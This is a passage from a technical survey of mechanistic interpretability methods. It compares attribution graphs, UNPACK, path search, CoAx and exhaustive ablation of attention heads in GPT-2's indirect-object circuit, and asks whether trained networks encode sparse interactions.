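The half rule gives the Shapley value for any single product with a baseline of 0, even if the same paths feed both factors. If path $i$ adds $g_i$ to the gate and $u_i$ to the signal, and the totals are $g$ and $u$, then

$$\phi_i = g_i u_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j \neq i}(g_i u_j + g_j u_i) = \tfrac12(g_i u + u_i g)$$

The right-hand side is the half rule. It no longer matches the Shapley value when one product feeds into another. For $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the half rule gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives each of the three a third.

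### Attribution graphs

An ordinary MLP mixes its inputs too thoroughly for this treatment to give readable paths. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the MLPs of two Anthropic models with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that approximates the MLPs' outputs. It uses millions of learned features, of which only a hundred or so are active at each token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". With the largest transcoder in place, an 18-layer research model gave the same top next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. For any one prompt, adding the difference between the MLPs' and the transcoder's outputs back as fixed error terms and freezing attention and normalization makes the model's outputs match the original's exactly.

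The nodes of an *attribution graph* are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is a sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which changes nothing, or goes through a frozen attention head, which applies a fixed matrix. One backward pass from $t$ adds up all the routes without listing them. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that determines whether it is active.

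A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, a path's strength is the product of its edges, and the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Influence ignores the sign of each contribution, so it is not a share of the output. If two edges contribute +3 and −2 to a node, its input is 1, but the edges get 60% and 40% of the influence even though the second one lowered the node's activity.

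To test the graphs for 20 prompts, the researchers removed every feature in them and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This is encouraging, but attention patterns stayed frozen during the removals, so the test could not detect any effect on where heads attended. Ameisen and colleagues also note that freezing attention nearly guarantees agreement on direct edges, so the real test is of indirect effects. When they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over further layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, also warns that an internally consistent graph might mispredict the original model. It checks its graphs by removing features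 in the unmodified generator.

A large contribution can also be useless even when the decomposition is exact. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* splits a one-layer model's prediction of the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" into a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. The model has no normalization. The highest-scoring tokens on the three paths were " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively, but "E" had the highest total because it scored fairly high on all three. The largest direct weight from the preceding token, "IN", was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

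### Attention as pairs of features

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that direct effects computed with frozen attention are exact but leave out the features' impact on attention patterns. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it.

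In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score is a product of the vector at the position that is looking (the query side) and the vector at the position it looks at (the key side). Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, turn both vectors into sums. Leaving out bias and error terms, the score becomes

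$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\,\big(\mathbf{u}_i^\top W \mathbf{v}_j\big)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features on the query and key sides, $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is the head's fixed matrix. If the features on each side are the players and the baseline is 0, each term is the Harsanyi dividend of a pair. The method therefore recovers joint effects that freezing hides, though only for the attention score. The score then competes with those of other positions to become an attention weight, and the terms don't explain who wins.

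In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the key-side feature for such names, only where these heads compute attention, made Haiku predict generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads compensate for the suppression, which would not happen in an undisturbed run.

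Finding which heads carry an edge is also difficult, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer, so each edge crosses at most one head, and the part of an edge that attention carries is a sum over heads. But edges then pass through the original MLPs, where the contributions are no longer linear.

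Knowing which heads carry a signal can be essential. When Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow or red, much the same "banana" features contributed to the answer in both cases, but different heads carried their signals. One set attended to "banana" when the color matched and another when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There may be many heads to examine, though. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use sparser attention. Accounting for 90% of an average edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs than in the ordinary model.

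### UNPACK

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, introduced UNPACK, which needs no transcoder and sends credit through attention patterns instead of freezing them. Its nodes are the input tokens, heads and MLPs of the original model at each text position. It begins with each component's direct contribution to the score of the predicted token, then works backward:

1. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head read from, and an MLP's credit among its neurons.
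2. It divides each of these shares among the earlier components that supplied the input. For a head, a third of the credit goes through the query, a third through the key and a third through the value.
3. It repeats both steps until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

Every chain of steps is a path with a signed score and labels for the query, key or value connections it used.

Signed contributions make the division unstable. If two components contribute +5 and −4, the total is 1, so their shares would be 5 and −4 times the credit being divided. UNPACK limits the shares by dividing by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 0.69 and −0.56, which add up to 0.14, so most of the credit is lost. Removing this safeguard made the results worse, so the version that works best is not efficient in Shapley's sense.

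The main test was indirect object identification (IOI), the behavior whose circuit Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice". Six versions of UNPACK were tested on the same 100 prompts. The worst ranked the correct name as the most important token on 1% of them, and the best did so on 97%. The best version also ranked it first on every prompt in four larger models. When traced back from individual heads, UNPACK's paths recovered all three known kinds of connection between heads. The expected source appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 or better among heads. This required knowing whether to look at the query, key or value. Otherwise, early heads and MLPs get high scores merely because so many paths pass through them.

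Chen, van Stein and Plaat also compared UNPACK's interaction scores with ablation in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they added up its scores with all later attention heads, and separately with all later MLPs. They then removed the component's output from the input to one of these groups and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the drop in performance averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

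These correlations are high, but each layer supplied only about five components, deliberately spread across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. More importantly, the experiment tested totals for single components. It did not remove any paths or test whether two removals together have the effect the scores imply.

### A three-player game inside each head

UNPACK splits each head's credit equally among the query, key and value by convention. *Circuit Fingerprints* instead computes the shares as exact Shapley values of a game among the three. For example, if a head contributes 1 only when it has the original key and value, regardless of which query it has, the query's share is 0 and the key and value get ½ each. In the IOI circuit, heads that write the correct name get most of their credit through the query, while heads that suppress the repeated name get most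 of theirs through the key.

The method mixes activations from two prompts, so it is not strictly a single-run method, but no later component responds to the changes. It measures contribution by how far the head's output points toward the correct answer, so the game is exact for that quantity and not for the model's behavior. It then scores edges by dividing each channel's share linearly among earlier components, so the edge scores are not Shapley values of the edges.

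*Circuit-model distance*, a common measure of the resulting circuits, measures how far the performance of circuits of various sizes is from the full model's, with 0 as the ideal. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.06, while two gradient-based edge methods scored 0.03. Its scores were close to theirs on most other tests.

### Searching for whole paths

Circuit searches usually rank edges one at a time. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for complete paths from input to output. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, removes the message at the start of a path, recalculates the next component with its other inputs unchanged, and passes on only the difference:

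$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

Nothing along the path itself is frozen, so each path in the four-path network gets its true leave-one-out effect, which double counts joint effects as usual.

The search starts at the output and extends a path backward only if its score so far exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path matters no more than the part already explored. The assumption fails if two paths into a component have effects of +5 and −5. The effects cancel, so the component appears unimportant and the search drops both paths.

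On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5% of the known circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. A benchmark comparison gives these circuit-model distances:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Estimating edges from slopes | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Estimating edges from averaged slopes | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
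| Path search, removing messages | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Path search, substituting messages from another prompt | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The path search matches the best edge method on GPT-2 small but does little better than random on Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges there, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. The benchmark also accepts only edge scores, so they had to add up the scores of all the paths through each edge, which discards the individual path scores that distinguish their method.

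*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the MLPs differently. It writes an MLP's output for a sum as its outputs for each part plus a "compensation" term. For $B$ in the four-path network, this gives $9 = 1 + 4 + 4$, where the last 4 is the compensation term and equals the pair's Harsanyi dividend. The sum is exact, but the skill paths don't include the compensation terms, so they leave out the joint effects.

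They applied this to three skills in GPT-2 small: using the previous token, repeating an earlier sequence (induction) and following a pattern shown in examples. An existing edge-pruning method produces circuits for the original text and for two altered texts that don't involve the skill. A path belongs to the skill if it often appears in the circuits for the original text but not in those for either altered text.

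Removing the 325 to 622 paths for a skill reduced agreement with the original output to at most 8%, compared with 18–30% after removing 500 random paths. The skill paths clearly matter, but removing any skill's paths also disrupted every other skill almost completely. This could be because the skills build on one another, as Chen, Yang and colleagues argue, or because the removal damaged the model more generally.

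The better evidence is a comparison with edge-based circuits. Between 59% and 81% of the edges in a more complex skill's paths also appeared in a simpler skill's paths, compared with 5–19% for edge-based circuits. An unrelated number-comparison task shared many edges with the previous-token skill but few with the other two, as expected. However, the most direct test of whether complex skills contain simpler ones is how much of the simpler skill appears in the complex one, and the reported percentages measure how much of the complex skill appears in the simpler one.

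### Cost and normal activity

Scores from an undisturbed run show where signals flowed on that prompt and how large they were, but not what would happen if a path were missing and other components changed in response. A backup head that stays inactive gets no credit, although it may be why removing another head has no effect. Suppressed features cause a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues found features for declining to answer that stay off when Claude recognizes a name. Explaining a mistaken answer can require knowing why those features were off, but attribution graphs show only active features by default.

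One argument for these methods is that they can take less compute than patching. Patching takes on the order of one run per edge, while UNPACK takes one run per prompt. An attribution graph needs a backward pass for each feature whose incoming edges it includes, but transcoders must be trained first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. UNPACK doesn't require this training, though Chen, van Stein and Plaat expect it to need further shortcuts for models above 10 billion parameters.

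The other defense is that an undisturbed run contains only values the model produced, while ablation can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Strange behavior in such a state may be poor evidence of how the model usually works. Ameisen and colleagues add that it is too strict to require a mechanism to be necessary when several mechanisms work in parallel, as the players in the OR game do.

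This is a good defense of single-run scores as descriptions of how an output arose. It doesn't help someone who wants to disable a behavior, because disabling it puts the model in a different state. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention, and Chen, van Stein and Plaat call their method a complement to intervention.

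## Exhaustive ablation in a small known circuit

Ideally, researchers would test a model with every combination of its components removed. This is feasible only for a few components at a time, so it helps to choose ones whose roles are already known. The best-studied set of such components is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

### The task and its heads

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. The usual measure is the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". GPT-2 small's average margin is 2.57, and a margin of that size makes the right name about 13 times as likely as the wrong one.

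Wang, Variengien and colleagues sorted the heads in this circuit by role:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- Previous-token heads record which token came just before each token, and induction heads use this record as another way to detect the repetition.
- S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name (S stands for subject).
- Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while negative name-movers lower its score.
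- Backup name-movers do little until the name-movers are gone, and then do part of their job.

### Self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed the name-movers and saw other heads contribute more to predicting the right name. Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can compensate for an ablated one in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model factual prompts and measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer, then how much that score changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also break the layers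 that depend on it. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less.

This model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the redundancy here.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed incomplete self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another.

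Perhaps 30% of the effect required no response from any other head or MLP. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalization divides it by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. The result therefore also depends on the type of ablation. In the last attention layer of one small model, where only the normalization could respond downstream, replacing a helpful head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score.

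### Removing name-movers and backups together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used zero ablation to measure how much the name-movers and backups in the IOI circuit compensate for each other.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head singly | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

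Comparing joint with summed losses suggests that heads within each group barely interact. The interaction is between the groups, since removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single-head losses. Calculated from removals, the dividend of the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, and the positive sign means they can replace each other. But about half of the original margin remains after all 11 heads are removed.

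Direct contributions and ablation-based measures divide the credit very differently here. In an undisturbed run, the name-movers directly add 2.52 to the margin and the backups add 0.57. Removing only the name-movers lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing only the backups lowers it by 0.30. If we treat the two groups as the only players and leave everything else on, their Shapley values are 0.64 for the name-movers and 0.66 for the backups. The name-movers therefore contribute more directly in normal use, but the backups matter about as much for whether the behavior survives ablation.

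The backups account for only part of the repair. After the name-movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39.

### A score for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues wanted a way to find backups without knowing them in advance. Their method, CoAx, requires the analyst to supply a primary set $S$, here the three name-movers. It then measures the effect of removing each other head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$:

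$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_u\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the list of next-token scores after removing the heads in $M$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in these scores as its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A head scores 0 if it matters equally with and without the primary set, and above 0 if it matters more after the primary set is removed. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

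A short proof shows why the second measurement can be necessary. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary path is on and 0 when it is off, and let a backup have activation $b = 1$. The output is a fixed vector plus

$$\big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,\mathbf{w}$$

With $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 for any $b$, so removing the backup changes nothing and the slope of the output with respect to $b$ is 0. An irrelevant head with activation 1 gives the same measurements, so no score computed only from a head's own activation, slope and single-removal effect in the intact model can distinguish the two heads. With $q = 0$, however, removing the backup eliminates $\mathbf{w}$, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

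CoAx also has an exact connection to dividends. If $w(R)$ is the loss from removing a group $R$, and $\tilde m$ denotes the dividends calculated from these losses, then

$$w(S \cup u) - w(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} \tilde m(R \cup u)$$

The dividends that don't involve $u$ appear in both losses and cancel. The term with $R$ empty is $u$'s ordinary single-removal effect, so everything else in the sum is an interaction, of any order, between $u$ and members of $S$. Two measurements per head therefore capture the combined effect of all these interactions, without testing every subset of $S$. (Gong and colleagues apply the identity to each token's score. CoAx then compares the sizes of the effects, so it is not a dividend itself.)

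However, terms in the sum can cancel. In the backup game, where $a$ and $b$ can replace each other and $c$ is always needed, removing $b$ after $a$ reduces the behavior by 0 + 1 = 1. Removing $b$ after both $a$ and $c$ reduces it by 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the behavior has already failed. An analyst who puts too much in the primary set can therefore miss a backup. In GPT-2 small, adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers made CoAx slightly worse at finding backups, and adding four made it much worse.

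### How well the score finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name-movers and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would average 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
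| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Same gradient method, difference between the two conditions | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates CoAx's advantage, because the gradient method isn't given the identities of the name-mover heads. It does almost as well when it has that information and uses the same before-and-after subtraction. The improvement comes mainly from comparing the two conditions. A version of CoAx restricted to pairwise interactions with the name-movers reached 0.927, so interactions among three or four heads added little to the ranking.

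As a control, the researchers tested whether any damage to the model would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name-movers as the primary set, the average AUC on new prompts was about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real name-movers. This is convincing evidence that CoAx responds to which heads are missing.

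It is less effective at producing a short list. Its top eight included only four of the eight known backups, although random selection would average fewer than one. Looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with the name-movers' is a simpler method, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. This does not contradict the proof, because the proof covers only measurements of one head at a time and real backups are not completely dormant.

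The known backups were originally found by removing the name-movers, which favors methods that do the same. Gong and colleagues therefore assembled a second list of five dormant heads, using attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were known backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and the activity method scored 0.955.

Tests of whether CoAx's top eight heads act as backups gave mixed results. With the name-movers removed, the researchers held these heads at their original outputs so that they could not compensate. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. But holding eight heads chosen by the gradient method, none of them a known backup, lowered the margin by 1.36, so a large fall doesn't show that the heads are backups.

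Gong and colleagues also removed the name-movers together with either the top eight heads or the known backups, and compared the results. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 per prompt, against 1.24 for random heads. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, but 0.99 is large given that removing the known backups and name-movers lowers the margin by only 1.30.

### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

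Earlier in 2026, Aghilar and colleagues had tested every combination of ten heads in the same circuit: three name-movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. For each of the 1,024 subsets, they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the subset with averages from 30 altered sentences, left the other heads on, and averaged the margin over 30 prompts. Doing this for five samples of prompts took 21 minutes in total on a single processor.

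The table shows how much each head adds to the margin when the other nine are off, and the least and most it adds to any subset of them. Head 10.0 is head 0 in layer 10, where layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Head | Role | Added alone | Least added | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
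| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |

Head 10.0 appears slightly harmful when it is restored with the other nine heads off, but it adds 0.78 when the right heads are also on. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching can barely detect heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11. This conclusion applies to restoring one head while the other nine are off. It doesn't tell us the effect of removing one head from the intact model.

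The result for 10.0 also fits its role. A name-mover copies a name, but without the S-inhibition heads, little steers it away from "John". The backups may have further reduced its apparent importance, because they were not among the ten players and so stayed on in every test.

The enumeration also gives each pair of heads two scores, computed across 256 contexts, one for each subset of the other eight heads. The synergy score is the size of the pair's largest positive joint effect, and the redundancy score is the size of its largest negative one. The table averages these scores over all pairs with the given roles and includes results from a later run with 26 heads.

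| Roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
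| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |

With ten heads, the strongest synergy is between the induction and S-inhibition heads, and the strongest redundancy is between the duplicate-token head and the induction head. This resembles the backup game. The duplicate-token and induction heads can each detect that "John" is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads are needed to use either signal.

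Because these scores are maxima, two heads with a synergy of 0.383 may help each other by that amount in only one context out of 256 and hardly interact in the rest. Most of the circuit may also be off in that context, which would make the score a poor guide to the effect of removing the two heads from a working model. Two name-movers have both a synergy and a redundancy score, and we can't tell from these which is more typical. The paper subtracts one from the other in its maps, which combines extremes from different contexts.

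Scores near zero are more informative. The duplicate-token and induction heads had a synergy of 0.000, so they gave each other essentially no help in any of the 256 contexts. The full table of 1,024 values would also yield exact Shapley values and average interactions, which would be more useful for dividing credit.

The paper's summary is unreliable in two places. It says that redundancy dominates in pairs of heads with the same role, but in the ten-head scores, pairs of name-movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both show more synergy than redundancy. It also says that the strongest synergistic pair, an induction head and an S-inhibition head, has a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. That figure can't be right, because the four pairs of this kind average 0.380 and the strongest must score at least that much.

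The results also depend on which heads are included. With 26 heads, synergy and redundancy are about equal for pairs of S-inhibition heads, and the duplicate-token and induction heads are no longer purely redundant. Head 8.6, which added 0.47 alone in the smaller game, adds only 0.02. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads holds up best. Testing all 67 million subsets of 26 heads at the earlier speed would take about two and a half years, so these results almost certainly come from a sample. A sample can miss the most extreme contexts, so it tends to understate the maxima.

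### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such patterns as logic gates on the edges of a circuit. AND and OR gates work like the AND and OR games, and an ADDER gate sums separate contributions. One unit can implement any of them. If two heads each send it a signal of 1, then with $x$ as the sum of the signals that arrive and $\mathrm{ReLU}$ as the function that turns negative numbers into 0:

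$$\text{AND: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

*Noising* starts from a normal run and replaces one edge's signal with its value on an altered prompt. *Denoising* starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one edge's original signal.

| Gate | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little effect |
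| OR | Little effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Clear effect | Clear effect |

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they miss some or all of the edges in OR gates. Gradient methods miss both edges of a two-input OR gate. A search that leaves earlier removals in place finds one of them, but which one depends on the search order. This is one reason repeated searches can return different circuits for the same behavior.

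Chen and colleagues run both procedures and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing a second edge from the same gate made little difference for AND and a large difference for ADDER, as expected. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. Removing a whole circuit found with both procedures did more damage than removing one of equal size found with noising alone. The labels depend on how many edges each procedure keeps, so Chen and colleagues had both keep about the same number.

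In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined edges from heads with different roles. The three name-mover heads fed the output through an ADDER gate, which agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the losses from ablating each head alone nearly add up to the loss from ablating all three.

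Other results agree less well with the enumeration. Chen and colleagues treat S-inhibition heads as interchangeable, but the ten-head scores show mainly synergy between them. Chen and colleagues also find that induction heads need both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, but that pair's synergy is only 0.024 in the enumeration. The two studies used different replacement values, and one removed edges while the other removed whole heads, so neither refutes the other.

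The three labels are also too coarse to describe every circuit, although Chen and colleagues say that any circuit can be built from them. In the four-path network, both procedures find both paths into the squaring component $B$, so $B$ is labeled an ADDER gate even though 4 of its 9 units of output are a joint effect. In the backup game, neither $a$ nor $b$ has any effect when noised or denoised alone, so testing one edge at a time misses both. Chen and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output. The enumeration suggests that the IOI circuit contains something close to a backup game, with the duplicate-token and induction heads as the replaceable players.

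### Other ablations, behaviors and models

All this detailed evidence comes from one small model released in 2019, and mostly from one behavior that people had already mapped by hand. Some of the tests show how far the evidence extends.

The choice of ablation seems to matter little for CoAx's ranking. Its AUC was 0.941 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.974 with averages, 0.961 with outputs sampled from other prompts or positions, and 0.963 with random noise of matching mean and spread. Removing single heads from the intact model was more sensitive to the choice, with AUCs from 0.603 to 0.753. Aghilar and colleagues used only averages for the ten heads. They varied the replacement values in small networks trained on artificial data, and the synergy and redundancy scores shifted by about 0.1 on average. A similar shift would be large compared with most of the pair scores for GPT-2's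 heads.

Gong and colleagues also tried four different primary sets in GPT-2 small, each with three kinds of prompt. They checked whether the heads with high CoAx scores were those whose compensation mattered most on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so the score provides little information about most heads outside the labeled case.

The researchers also tested eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. No list of known backups exists for these models, so they needed a different test. The researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and removed the model's four strongest induction heads, which help predict the copy. They then removed ten more heads chosen by CoAx or another method, and divided the total damage by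 the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

CoAx did better than random selection in all eight models, with an average ratio of 6.70. The gradient method that had scored 0.665 on the IOI backups averaged 6.86 without any before-and-after comparison. Much of both averages came from one Qwen model, where the ratios were above 22. Damage of any kind also raises a method's score on this test, and Gong and colleagues argue from the IOI results that greater damage doesn't mean a method has found the right heads. The results show that CoAx finds important heads in larger models, but not that it finds their backups.

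## Whether trained networks use only a few interactions

Testing all 1,024 subsets of ten heads yields 1,024 dividends, which are no easier to interpret than the outputs they came from. But if most of the dividends were close to zero, a short list of the large ones would show which groups of heads matter and roughly predict the output for any subset. The algebra doesn't guarantee that most dividends are close to zero, so this has to be tested on trained networks.

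Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied this question in more than 20 papers. The players in the experiments below are parts of the input, such as words or image regions, rather than heads or paths.

### How many dividends are large

In an early study, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) trained small networks on tabular data, images and 3D point clouds. They masked every subset of an input's variables, calculated all the dividends, and counted those larger than 5% of the largest. Each input had only about 20 to 80 dividends above that threshold.

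Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report the group's newest results in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They tested image classifiers, a point-cloud classifier and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each input, they chose nine or ten words, phrases or regions as players and left the rest of the input unchanged. They described the outputs with AND terms, which count only when all members of a group of players are present, and OR terms, which count when at least one is. Ten players allow 2,048 such terms. The average number of large terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not depend much on model size. The 100 largest terms predicted the outputs on all masked versions of the input with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

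That is a very good fit, and 100 terms could not fit a table of random numbers nearly as well. But the method is designed to produce a short list, because it minimizes the total size of the terms while allowing a small error on each masked input. The result also depends on the choice of players, and the researchers picked the phrases by hand. Treating "take it easy" as one player instead of three turns a three-word interaction into a single-player effect. A good fit also doesn't show how much the players interact, because a purely additive model of ten players would need only ten terms.

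Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) provide an independent check in *Learning to Understand*. They calculated all the dividends for inputs with about 20 variables, using a breast cancer classifier and two language tasks. A nearly perfect fit required a few thousand of the roughly one million dividends, which is less than 1% but still far too many for a person to read.

### Short in one basis, long in another

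A *basis* is a set of terms that can be combined to express every function in exactly one way. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) describes the AND terms, whose coefficients are the dividends, as a classical basis for functions of this kind. OR terms and a constant form another. The Fourier basis is a third, in which a group's coefficient is added if an even number of its members are on and subtracted if an odd number are.

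An OR of two inputs has dividends of 1 for each input and −1 for the pair, so it needs three AND terms but only one OR term. Parity, which is XOR for any number of inputs, instead needs only a few terms in the Fourier basis.

| Function | AND terms needed | OR terms needed | Fourier terms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of 2 inputs | 3 (1, 1, −1) | 1 (1) | 4 (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) |
| Parity of 2 inputs | 3 (1, 1, −2) | 3 (−1, −1, 2) | 2 (½, −½) |
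| OR of 10 inputs | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity of 10 inputs | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

(All but one of the 1,024 Fourier terms for the ten-input OR have a size of about 0.001, so a count of large terms would find only one. The count depends on the threshold as well as on the basis.)

Zhang and colleagues allow both AND and OR terms, which gives them about twice as many terms as they need, so the same table of outputs has many exact descriptions. Two-input parity, for instance, can be written as one OR term minus one AND term. The number of interactions therefore depends on the chosen description as well as on the network.

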